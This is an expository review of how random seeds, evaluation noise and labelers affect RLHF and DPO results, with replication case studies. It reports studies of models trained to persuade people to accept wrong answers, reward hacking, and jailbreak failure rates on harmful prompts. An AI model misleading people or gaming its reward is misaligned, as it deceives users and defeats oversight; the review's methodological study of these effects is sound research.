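Two models with the same average score can fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues tested this with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 text mixtures with three seeds each. They put each base model through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO twice, including safety examples, with seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. This produced 150 models.

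The team then tested the models on 3,212 prompts designed to get harmful help despite safety training. They sampled 20 responses to each prompt and calculated a failure rate, the share that were not refusals. The table shows how closely these rates matched between two models, and how often a prompt that succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on one model also did so on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates across prompts | Prompts that succeed on both |
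|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining text, but different seeds | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new seed for fine-tuning and DPO barely changed which prompts caused failures, but a new pretraining seed changed them considerably. Switching to other pretraining text added little more. When Chang and colleagues matched models by their failure rates, they identified the correct base model among all 75 every time, and 98 percent of the time with only 50 random prompts.

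The choice of pretraining text accounted for 49 percent of the variance between models in average failure rate, the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the seed for fine-tuning and DPO for the remaining 19 percent. These shares are uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for the first from 12 to 70 percent, but the fine-tuning and DPO seed seems to matter more for the average rate than for the pattern of failures. This is possible because uniform shifts don't affect a correlation. If one seed produces a model that refuses every kind of request slightly less often, its average failure rate rises but its correlation with another model stays the same.

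One run can therefore be misleading even about averages. When Chang and colleagues compared two text mixtures using one model from each, the mixture with the lower average failure rate across six models had the higher failure rate in 23.4 percent of comparisons.

Seeds can also change how easily irrelevant details sway a model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgment. In one test, the model decides what share of a budget to allocate. In a second version, it first answers whether the share should be more than 74 percent. A higher allocation in the second version shows anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a number just mentioned. Bias scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning the added detail has no systematic effect.

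Itzhak and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, with three seeds for each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Some bias scores were stable across seeds, but others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, did. But the bias scores have twice the possible range of MMLU accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, so this doesn't show that biases are less stable relative to their scale.

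Averaging over seeds helped only partly. The correlation between the three-seed averages and the biases of the original developers' fine-tuned models was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The mismatch may also come from differences in training, because Itzhak and colleagues trained adapters rather than the whole model and used a small part of T5's original data.

The researchers also swapped the fine-tuning datasets between the two base models. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in their pretraining text, so the result does not isolate the effect of pretraining. It fits the findings of Chang's team, and those of Eisenstein and colleagues on reward models.

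An average can also vary more between training runs than a particular behaviour does. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to reason in Greek. They trained the same configuration with three seeds, which changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data.

| Seed | Average test score | Logic score | Answers without the required final line | Typical share of reasoning in Greek |
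|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The average score fell by more than 7 points in one run, but all three models reasoned in Greek. This is probably because almost every training example demonstrated Greek reasoning, while the examples gave less guidance on how to format answers or solve logic problems. Underspecification would have the same effect in RLHF, so behaviour that nearly all preference pairs agree on should recur with a new random seed more often than behaviour that few pairs address.

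### Variation from the evaluation

A finished model can get different scores on the same test because it samples its answers at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this on mathematics problems with checkable answers, not on human preferences. They tested nine models 20 times each on three benchmarks, changing only the evaluation seed. One benchmark, AIME'24, has 30 questions, so each extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

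The reported standard deviations across repeated tests of one model are 5 to 15 points. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score can be at most 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure probably describes the range between high and low scores. Even so, repeated tests of one model could easily differ by more than the improvement a paper claims for a new method. Several published gains from further reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell within the range of scores the model got before that training.

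The testing setup had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the responses are, moved scores by up to 15 points. The same model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on small benchmarks and using the same software and hardware for every model.

Repeating an evaluation on the same questions removes only some of its uncertainty. Let p_i be the model's chance of success on question i, and let p̄ be the average over all questions. The variance of a single result on a randomly chosen question splits into two parts:

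p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

Var(p_i) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for that model. E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is the average variance from sampling an answer. Suppose a model averages 30 percent on 30 questions. It might always solve the same nine questions and never solve the others. Every evaluation seed would then give exactly 30 percent, but the score would still have a standard error of 8.4 points as an estimate for similar new questions. At the other extreme, the model might have a 30 percent chance of solving each question. The standard error of 8.4 points would then come entirely from sampling answers, and averaging ten evaluation runs would reduce it to 2.6 points.

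Most real tests are somewhere in between. When two models answer the same questions, differences in question difficulty affect both models and partly cancel in the comparison. The same analysis applies to a win rate if p_i is the chance that the judge prefers the model's response to prompt i, but the judge's inconsistency then adds to the second part.

Chang and colleagues had to separate sampling noise from real differences between models. If a model's true failure rate on a prompt is 50 percent, a rate measured from 20 responses has a standard error of 11 points. Two identical models would therefore not have perfectly correlated results. The team compared the rates from two halves of each model's responses and used the match to estimate a reliability, ρ, the correlation expected between two complete sets of responses from the same model. They then corrected the correlation between models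 a and b:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

For example, an observed correlation of 0.93 with reliabilities of 0.95 becomes 0.98 after correction. The correlations in the table above already include this correction, so sampling only 20 responses does not explain the drop from 0.984 to 0.811.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos avoided sampling noise by having the model always choose its most probable next token. All three runs answered the same test questions, so the spread between their scores, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, came from training. They report an uncertainty of plus or minus 3.4 points from using only 1,000 test questions and conclude that training variation was about twice as large. If 3.4 points is a 95 percent margin, as its size suggests, the standard error is 1.7 points and training variation was about 2.5 times as large.

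With only three runs, however, the standard deviation of 4.4 points is very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, its 95 percent interval runs from 2.3 to 28 points.

Running more seeds does not correct errors that a judge makes consistently. Chang and colleagues' automated judge gave an average failure rate of 52.8 percent. When the team checked a sample of its labels by hand and corrected for the errors, the rate fell to 27.8 percent. Comparisons between models were less affected. On 1,200 responses that two of the researchers labeled, failures were still more correlated between models with the same base model than between models with different ones. The difference in correlation was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's.

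### Adding up the variation

Suppose researchers want to know how much an average win rate would change if someone repeated a whole RLHF project. They recruit P labeler pools and train M reward models on each pool's labels. They then train R policies with each reward model and compare every policy with a fixed opponent on n prompts. If all the random effects are independent, the variance of the overall average is

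V = s²_pool / P + s²_RM / (PM) + s²_run / (PMR) + s²_eval / (PMRn)

The symbols in the numerators are variances:

- s²_pool is the variance between labeler pools in the average win rate of policies trained on their labels.
- s²_RM is the variance between reward models trained on the same pool's labels.
- s²_run is the variance between policies trained with the same reward model.
- s²_eval is the variance of one judged comparison, which is p(1 − p) for a win rate of p.

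DPO has no separate reward model, so the second term disappears and M equals 1. The formula also assumes that each policy gets its own random sample of prompts. If all policies answer the same prompts, the difficulty of those prompts affects every policy and does not average out over runs.

To estimate s²_run, the variance between runs, researchers have to subtract the variance due to evaluation noise from the variance they observe. For example, several policies trained with the same reward model might have win rates near 55 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each policy is evaluated on 500 prompts, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or 2.2 points. The variance between runs is then about 3² − 2.2², or 4.2, which gives a standard deviation of about 2 points.

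Now suppose that one method has a win rate of 55 percent and another has 50 percent, with one run of each. Each result has a training error of 2 points and an evaluation error of 2.2 points. The standard error of the 5-point gap is

√(2 × (2² + 2.2²)) = 4.2 points

The gap is therefore 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the first method is better. Counting only the evaluation error would give 1.6. If the team trains five policies with each method and evaluates them on separate sets of 500 prompts, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the same gap becomes 2.6 standard errors.

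Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for choosing the number of runs in advance. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each method needs about

2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)² runs

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score, including evaluation noise. In the example, σ is 3 points and Δ is 5 points, so each method needs about eight runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed 11 runs per version to confirm their largest accuracy difference, 6.3 points, and 40 per version to confirm a difference of 3.2 points, but they lacked the resources for either.

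Adding policy runs reduces only the last two terms of V. The next table shows the standard error of one method's average win rate after adding a standard deviation of 3 points between labeler pools and 2 points between reward models to the invented example.

| Design | Policies trained | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One pool, one reward model, one policy | 1 | 4.7 points |
| One pool, one reward model, five policies | 5 | 3.8 points |
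| One pool, one reward model, 100 policies | 100 | 3.6 points |
| One pool, five reward models, one policy each | 5 | 3.4 points |
| Five pools, one reward model and one policy each | 5 | 2.1 points |

Training a hundred policies with one reward model gives a less precise estimate than training five policies, each with its own reward model, and using five labeler pools gives a much more precise estimate than either. It is also the most expensive option, because each new pool has to supply a full set of labels. Dividing the existing labels among five groups of labelers would be cheaper, but each reward model would then learn from a fifth of the data and might be worse.

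Chang and colleagues' measurements show the same effect with base models in place of labeler pools. When one model's average failure rate was used to estimate the rate for its mixture of pretraining text, the standard error was 3.44 points. With three base models per mixture, the error fell to 1.99 points. If the pretraining run and the safety-training seed contribute to the variance in a ratio of 32 to 19, as they estimated, repeating the safety training three times on one base model would reduce the error only to about 3 points.

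When two methods train on the same labels, any effect of the labeler pool that is equal for both cancels out when they are compared. s²_pool then has to measure how much the gap between the methods varies across pools. A study with a single pool cannot estimate this variance, so its error bars omit it, even if it is larger than every term they include.

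## Attempts to replicate published RLHF findings

Few teams have repeated a published RLHF experiment and reported how the outcome compared. Four studies come close, but they test very different claims and aren't a random sample of the literature, so they can't show how often RLHF findings replicate overall.

### OpenAI's summarization project, rebuilt

Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that larger models produced better summaries at each stage of RLHF. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tested whether this trend would replicate with new code and with Pythia, a family of open models, at three sizes in place of OpenAI's models. They reused the Reddit posts, the reference summaries and the original labelers' judgments on 92,858 training pairs, but had GPT-3.5 judge the finished summaries instead of people. They also used a single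 learning rate, which sets the size of training updates, while the original team had tuned it separately for each stage. They trained every stage with four random seeds at each model size.

| Parameters | Reward model accuracy on held-out human labels | Reward model agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8 ± 0.2% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9 ± 0.3% | 73% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9 ± 0.4% | 77% |

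Larger reward models predicted human choices better, and the gaps between sizes were at least five times the standard deviation across seeds. Win rates against the human-written reference summaries also rose with size, to nearly 80 percent for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy. This rise is weaker evidence, because larger reward models also agreed more with GPT-3.5, which judged the summaries. A policy optimized against a reward model that agrees with the judge will do well with that judge, so people might see a smaller improvement. PPO also made summaries longer, and longer summaries won more often. But PPO beat supervised fine-tuning at every relative length, so length alone doesn't explain its advantage.

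Two of the four PPO runs at 1 billion parameters failed. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20 percent of the time. Both policies drifted far from the starting model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". These runs still scored higher on the training objective, even after the KL penalty, so a team watching only the training curves would have missed the failures. Two failures in four runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

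Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details. Three of them show how easily a new team could get a different result:

- Each summary ends with a special marker, and software adds padding after short texts to make them equally long. Many programs use the same marker for both purposes. Because training ignores padding, the model then never learns to stop writing.
- The reward model learns to score a summary only at its end marker, so the score of an unfinished summary has no meaning. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed score of −1. They inferred from OpenAI's released model and earlier code that the original team had probably done the same.
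- An optional step rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. It made summaries shorter and lowered win rates, although policies trained with and without it did about equally well at the same length.

The code, base models and runs were all new, so the recovered trend is a replication and not just a rerun. But the training labels were the original ones, so variation across the four seeds reflects the reward-model and policy-run terms of the variance formula for a whole project, but not the labeler-pool term.

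The choice of comparisons may affect a reward model's measured accuracy more than the seed does. The 1-billion-parameter reward models matched the held-out labels on 50.8 percent of pairs in one batch of the original validation data and 77.1 percent in another, with standard deviations across seeds of 1.0 and 1.6 points. The original team documented little about how the batches differ, so the gap could come from the labelers, the posts or the models that wrote the summaries.

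### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that standard RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In the paper's main task, a model reads a story of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on this task with PPO. One reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and another from people's judgments of similar arguments.

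People had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. After the model was trained with the Chatbot Arena reward model, they approved its answer 9.4 percentage points more often, although it was correct about as often as before. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong answer 70.2 percent of the time, up from 46.7 percent. In a programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points.

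Fluri, Chandna and Carroll wanted to build on this work and began by rerunning its code with the Chatbot Arena reward model. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, which reproduced the simulated part of the result. But the trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it in about 98 percent of their answers. The starting model released with the original code already chose B 88.5 percent of the time.

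The training code cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to settle the question. A model that answered all the other questions correctly and guessed on these would be right at most about 57 percent of the time. This ceiling is rough because a partial clue can improve a guess, but it leaves little room for accuracy to rise. The reward model received no story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

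Fluri and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. It doesn't fit in Llama 2's context window, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering, and made some smaller changes.

| Version | Base model | Story | Reasoning first | Accuracy before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | No | about 52%, then about 50% |
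| Corrected | Llama 3.1 | Complete for both | Yes | 49%, then 72% |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1 | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Yes | little better than guessing after PPO |

In the corrected version, accuracy rose by 23 points along with the reward. In the published training curves, accuracy instead rises from 36 to 70 percent. Guessing should give 50 percent, so the lower starting point suggests that some early answers were incomplete or in the wrong format, and part of the rise may come from the model learning to finish its answers. The final accuracy is still far higher than a model could reach from the shortened stories.

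Fluri and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one change at a time to isolate its effect. Putting the truncation back lowered accuracy almost to chance, so the missing text explains why the original model could not learn to answer correctly. But even with the text missing, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better, entirely to the missing information. Their ablation contradicts this, because putting the truncation back did not bring back reward hacking as they define it. The new base model, the reasoning or one of the smaller changes must have contributed, but they did not test these separately.

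Their definition requires accuracy to fall, whereas Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rises without a matching gain in accuracy. A model that learns to argue better while still guessing would fit the latter claim, and only human judges could show whether the ablation produced such a model.

Nobody has repeated the human study. The corrected experiment covers only one of the three original settings, and Fluri and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between seeds. Each run took about three days on eight GPUs, which limited what they could try. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the prompts, but they did not retrain a model with the complete prompts.

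The original authors stand by their claim that the effect was unintended. They reply that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people who supervise a model often have no time to check long sources. That is a realistic concern, but the people in their study had three minutes to consult the story, while the reward model never received it. Fluri and colleagues add that the paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing story, which makes it hard for readers to see the setup as a deliberate choice.

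The human measurements remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, which did persuade people to accept more wrong answers. The re-examination weakens the inference that ordinary RLHF would do the same when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. It also shows that rerunning code can miss a flaw, since the first rerun reproduced the flaw along with the result.

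### Active selection of preference pairs

Labels cost money, so several teams have proposed collecting only the most informative ones. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 with mixed success, and Muldrew and colleagues (2024) and Kveton and colleagues (2025) later proposed versions for DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one such method beats choosing pairs at random.

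The policy writes several responses to each prompt during training, and a judge labels some of the pairs. The active method first selects the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write, then takes the pairs whose two responses differ most in the reward implied by DPO. The random method picks pairs without using either measure. Both methods used the same number of labels and ran for 625 training steps.

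The team ran 27 combinations of dataset, judge and policy, with three seeds for each method. The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges. The judge that supplied the labels also measured each trained policy's win rate against the starting model. The table shows six of the combinations.

| Dataset | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
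|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2% | 66.4 ± 1.0% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 ± 2.7% | 72.0 ± 1.9% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1% | 49.0 ± 0.9% |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 ± 3.2% | 61.5 ± 1.7% |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 ± 38.7% | 96.5 ± 0.3% |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 ± 2.0% | 43.9 ± 34.1% |

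Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. If the two methods were equally good and the combinations were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. But random selection won all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges, some by margins far larger than the spread between seeds. In those settings, the active method was clearly worse than random selection.

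The largest apparent gains for active selection have very large standard deviations. With DeBERTa as judge on harmlessness, one method's result was 73.7 ± 38.7 percent, which three runs would produce if two reached about 96 percent and the third reached 29 percent. One collapsed run can therefore give the other method a 23-point advantage.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection might at least prevent such collapses in fragile models. They also tested every policy on seven general benchmarks, and the average score fell by more than 9 points in six combinations with random selection and three with active selection. That difference is too small to support the suggestion, especially since the policy in the last row of the table collapsed only with active selection.

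Win rates could also hide a collapse in the model's output. In one run with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate was above 70 percent even then.

The active method took about 20 times as long per round of labeling and training. The extra time is hard to justify when a program supplies the labels, but could matter less with paid labelers. The comparison covers only the end of training, so it could miss a method that reaches the same quality with fewer labels. Oh and colleagues tested one variant and did not rerun the earlier experiments under their original conditions. Their results show that the benefit doesn't carry over to these newer models and judges, but not that the earlier reports were wrong.

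### Rankings from simulated and human labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, asked whether RLHF methods developed on cheap simulated labels would rank in the same order when trained on human labels. They built 13 simulated labelers from language models with different prompts, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They also hired 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 by how well they agreed with the researchers on a test. Both groups labeled responses that a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B wrote to the same 10,000 instructions.

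The team then trained models with each method twice, once on simulated labels and once on human labels. Simulated labelers judged the first set of models, and people judged the second. The two resulting rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 across all the systems tested, where 1 means the rankings are identical. This figure includes models such as GPT-4 that the team did not train, for which only the judge changed. Without them, the correlation was 0.94.

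Even the lower figure is based on six systems, two of which learned from demonstrations alone. Only four used preference labels and had results from both sources. The table shows how much the win rate of each of these four differed from the starting model's.

| Method | Gain with simulated labels and judges | Gain with human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.1 points | 10.8 points |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
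| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on the best responses) | 5.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | −0.1 points | −6.4 points |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Each gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points from the evaluation alone, so the differences between the columns in the size of the gains could be noise.

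In a further test, people judged the PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels. Its win rate was 43 percent, compared with 44 percent for the starting model and 55 percent for PPO trained on human labels. Simulated judges had measured a 10-point gain over the starting model. The simulated labels were therefore useful for identifying the best method, but training on them did not produce a model that people liked better. Training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, without the added noise, did produce a better model, with a win rate of 50 percent.

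For studying overoptimization, however, the noisy simulated labels were the better substitute for human labels. With both, win rates rose and then fell as training pushed the reward higher. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates never fell, so a team that used only those cleaner labels would wrongly conclude that more optimization is safe. Dubois and colleagues traced most of this difference to the random flips in the noisy labels.

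### The missing test with new labelers

None of these studies had new people compare the responses to the prompts in a published RLHF experiment and then retrained the policy on their preferences. A literature search found no such study, though one may exist under another description. Such a study would test most directly whether a finding depends on its original labelers. Neither InstructGPT's held-out labelers nor the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study supplied labels for training a policy.

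*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) has nearly the right design for testing whether results replicate with new labelers. It kept the responses in existing preference datasets, replaced the human labels with labels from PaLM 2, and trained new reward models and policies, but this made the new labeler a language model rather than a person. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected new human comparisons every week, but it did so on its own models' latest responses, to build a product rather than to check an earlier result.

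Recent open projects can avoid collecting new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a public post-training recipe, takes prompts from Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF dataset. During reinforcement learning, it doesn't use the dataset's preference labels and gets every reward from Skywork, an existing open model. Another team could repeat this recipe cheaply, but its results would also depend on the preferences used to train Skywork.

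New labels are expensive but not prohibitively so. Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. At that rate, relabeling the 92,858 training pairs that Huang and colleagues used would cost about $28,000. Training and supervising labelers as closely as Stiennon and colleagues did would probably raise the cost.

The AlpacaFarm study comes closest to a replication with human labelers. It collected labels from a new pool of people, used them to train a model with PPO and found that people preferred the result to the starting model, as Ouyang and colleagues had found for InstructGPT. But the instructions, responses and base model were also new, so the study supports the general finding but doesn't isolate the effect of changing the labelers.

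### Direction, ranking, size and behaviour

The claim that RLHF improves on its starting model has the best replication record. PPO beat supervised fine-tuning in Huang's project and, with human labels, in AlpacaFarm, although the two used different tasks, code, base models and judges. A single attempt can still miss the effect, as the two failed 1-billion-parameter runs did. PPO did not improve accuracy in Wen's experiment, but the reward model there could not tell right answers from wrong ones, and a null result is informative about RLHF only if the reward carries information about the quality being measured.

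Rankings were consistent where the gaps between methods were wide. In AlpacaFarm, 17 points separated the best and worst of the four methods under human evaluation. The gains claimed for most new DPO variants are far smaller. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics problems, using five seeds each and preference pairs made from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's own solutions. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. The best scored 4.1 points higher (p = 0.013, against a threshold of 0.0026), so five seeds may have been too few to confirm a real gain. Lambert likewise considers the choice among such algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

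Li also found that the ranking of methods can reverse with model size. A variant called SimPO came last among the methods compared at 3 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. The scoring may explain part of the reversal. At 3 billion parameters, the untrained model got 63 percent under lenient scoring but only 11 percent when its answers had to follow an exact format. Li also found that a software fault had made supervised and preference training ignore the random seed. Runs that were supposed to be separate were therefore identical, which would make any method look perfectly reproducible.

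There is less evidence on effect sizes. Huang's win rates come from GPT-3.5's judgments and the original ones from people's, so the two are not comparable. In AlpacaFarm, PPO produced a gain of about 10 points when the training labels and the judgments were both human or both simulated, but the gain disappeared when people judged a model trained on simulated labels. Effect sizes therefore depend on both the labels and the judge, and a replication that changes only one of them should not be expected to produce the same number. Nobody has yet tried to replicate the most alarming figure in Wen's study, a 23.5-point rise in wrong answers that people accepted.

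Longer output is the behaviour that recurs most consistently. After training, summaries grew longer in Huang's work and in Eisenstein and colleagues' work on reward models, as did responses in AlpacaFarm. Crowdworkers and simulated labelers in AlpacaFarm both preferred longer responses, so changing labelers did not remove the reward for length. The size of the increase still depends on the code, since rescaling the rewards shortened the summaries in Huang's work.
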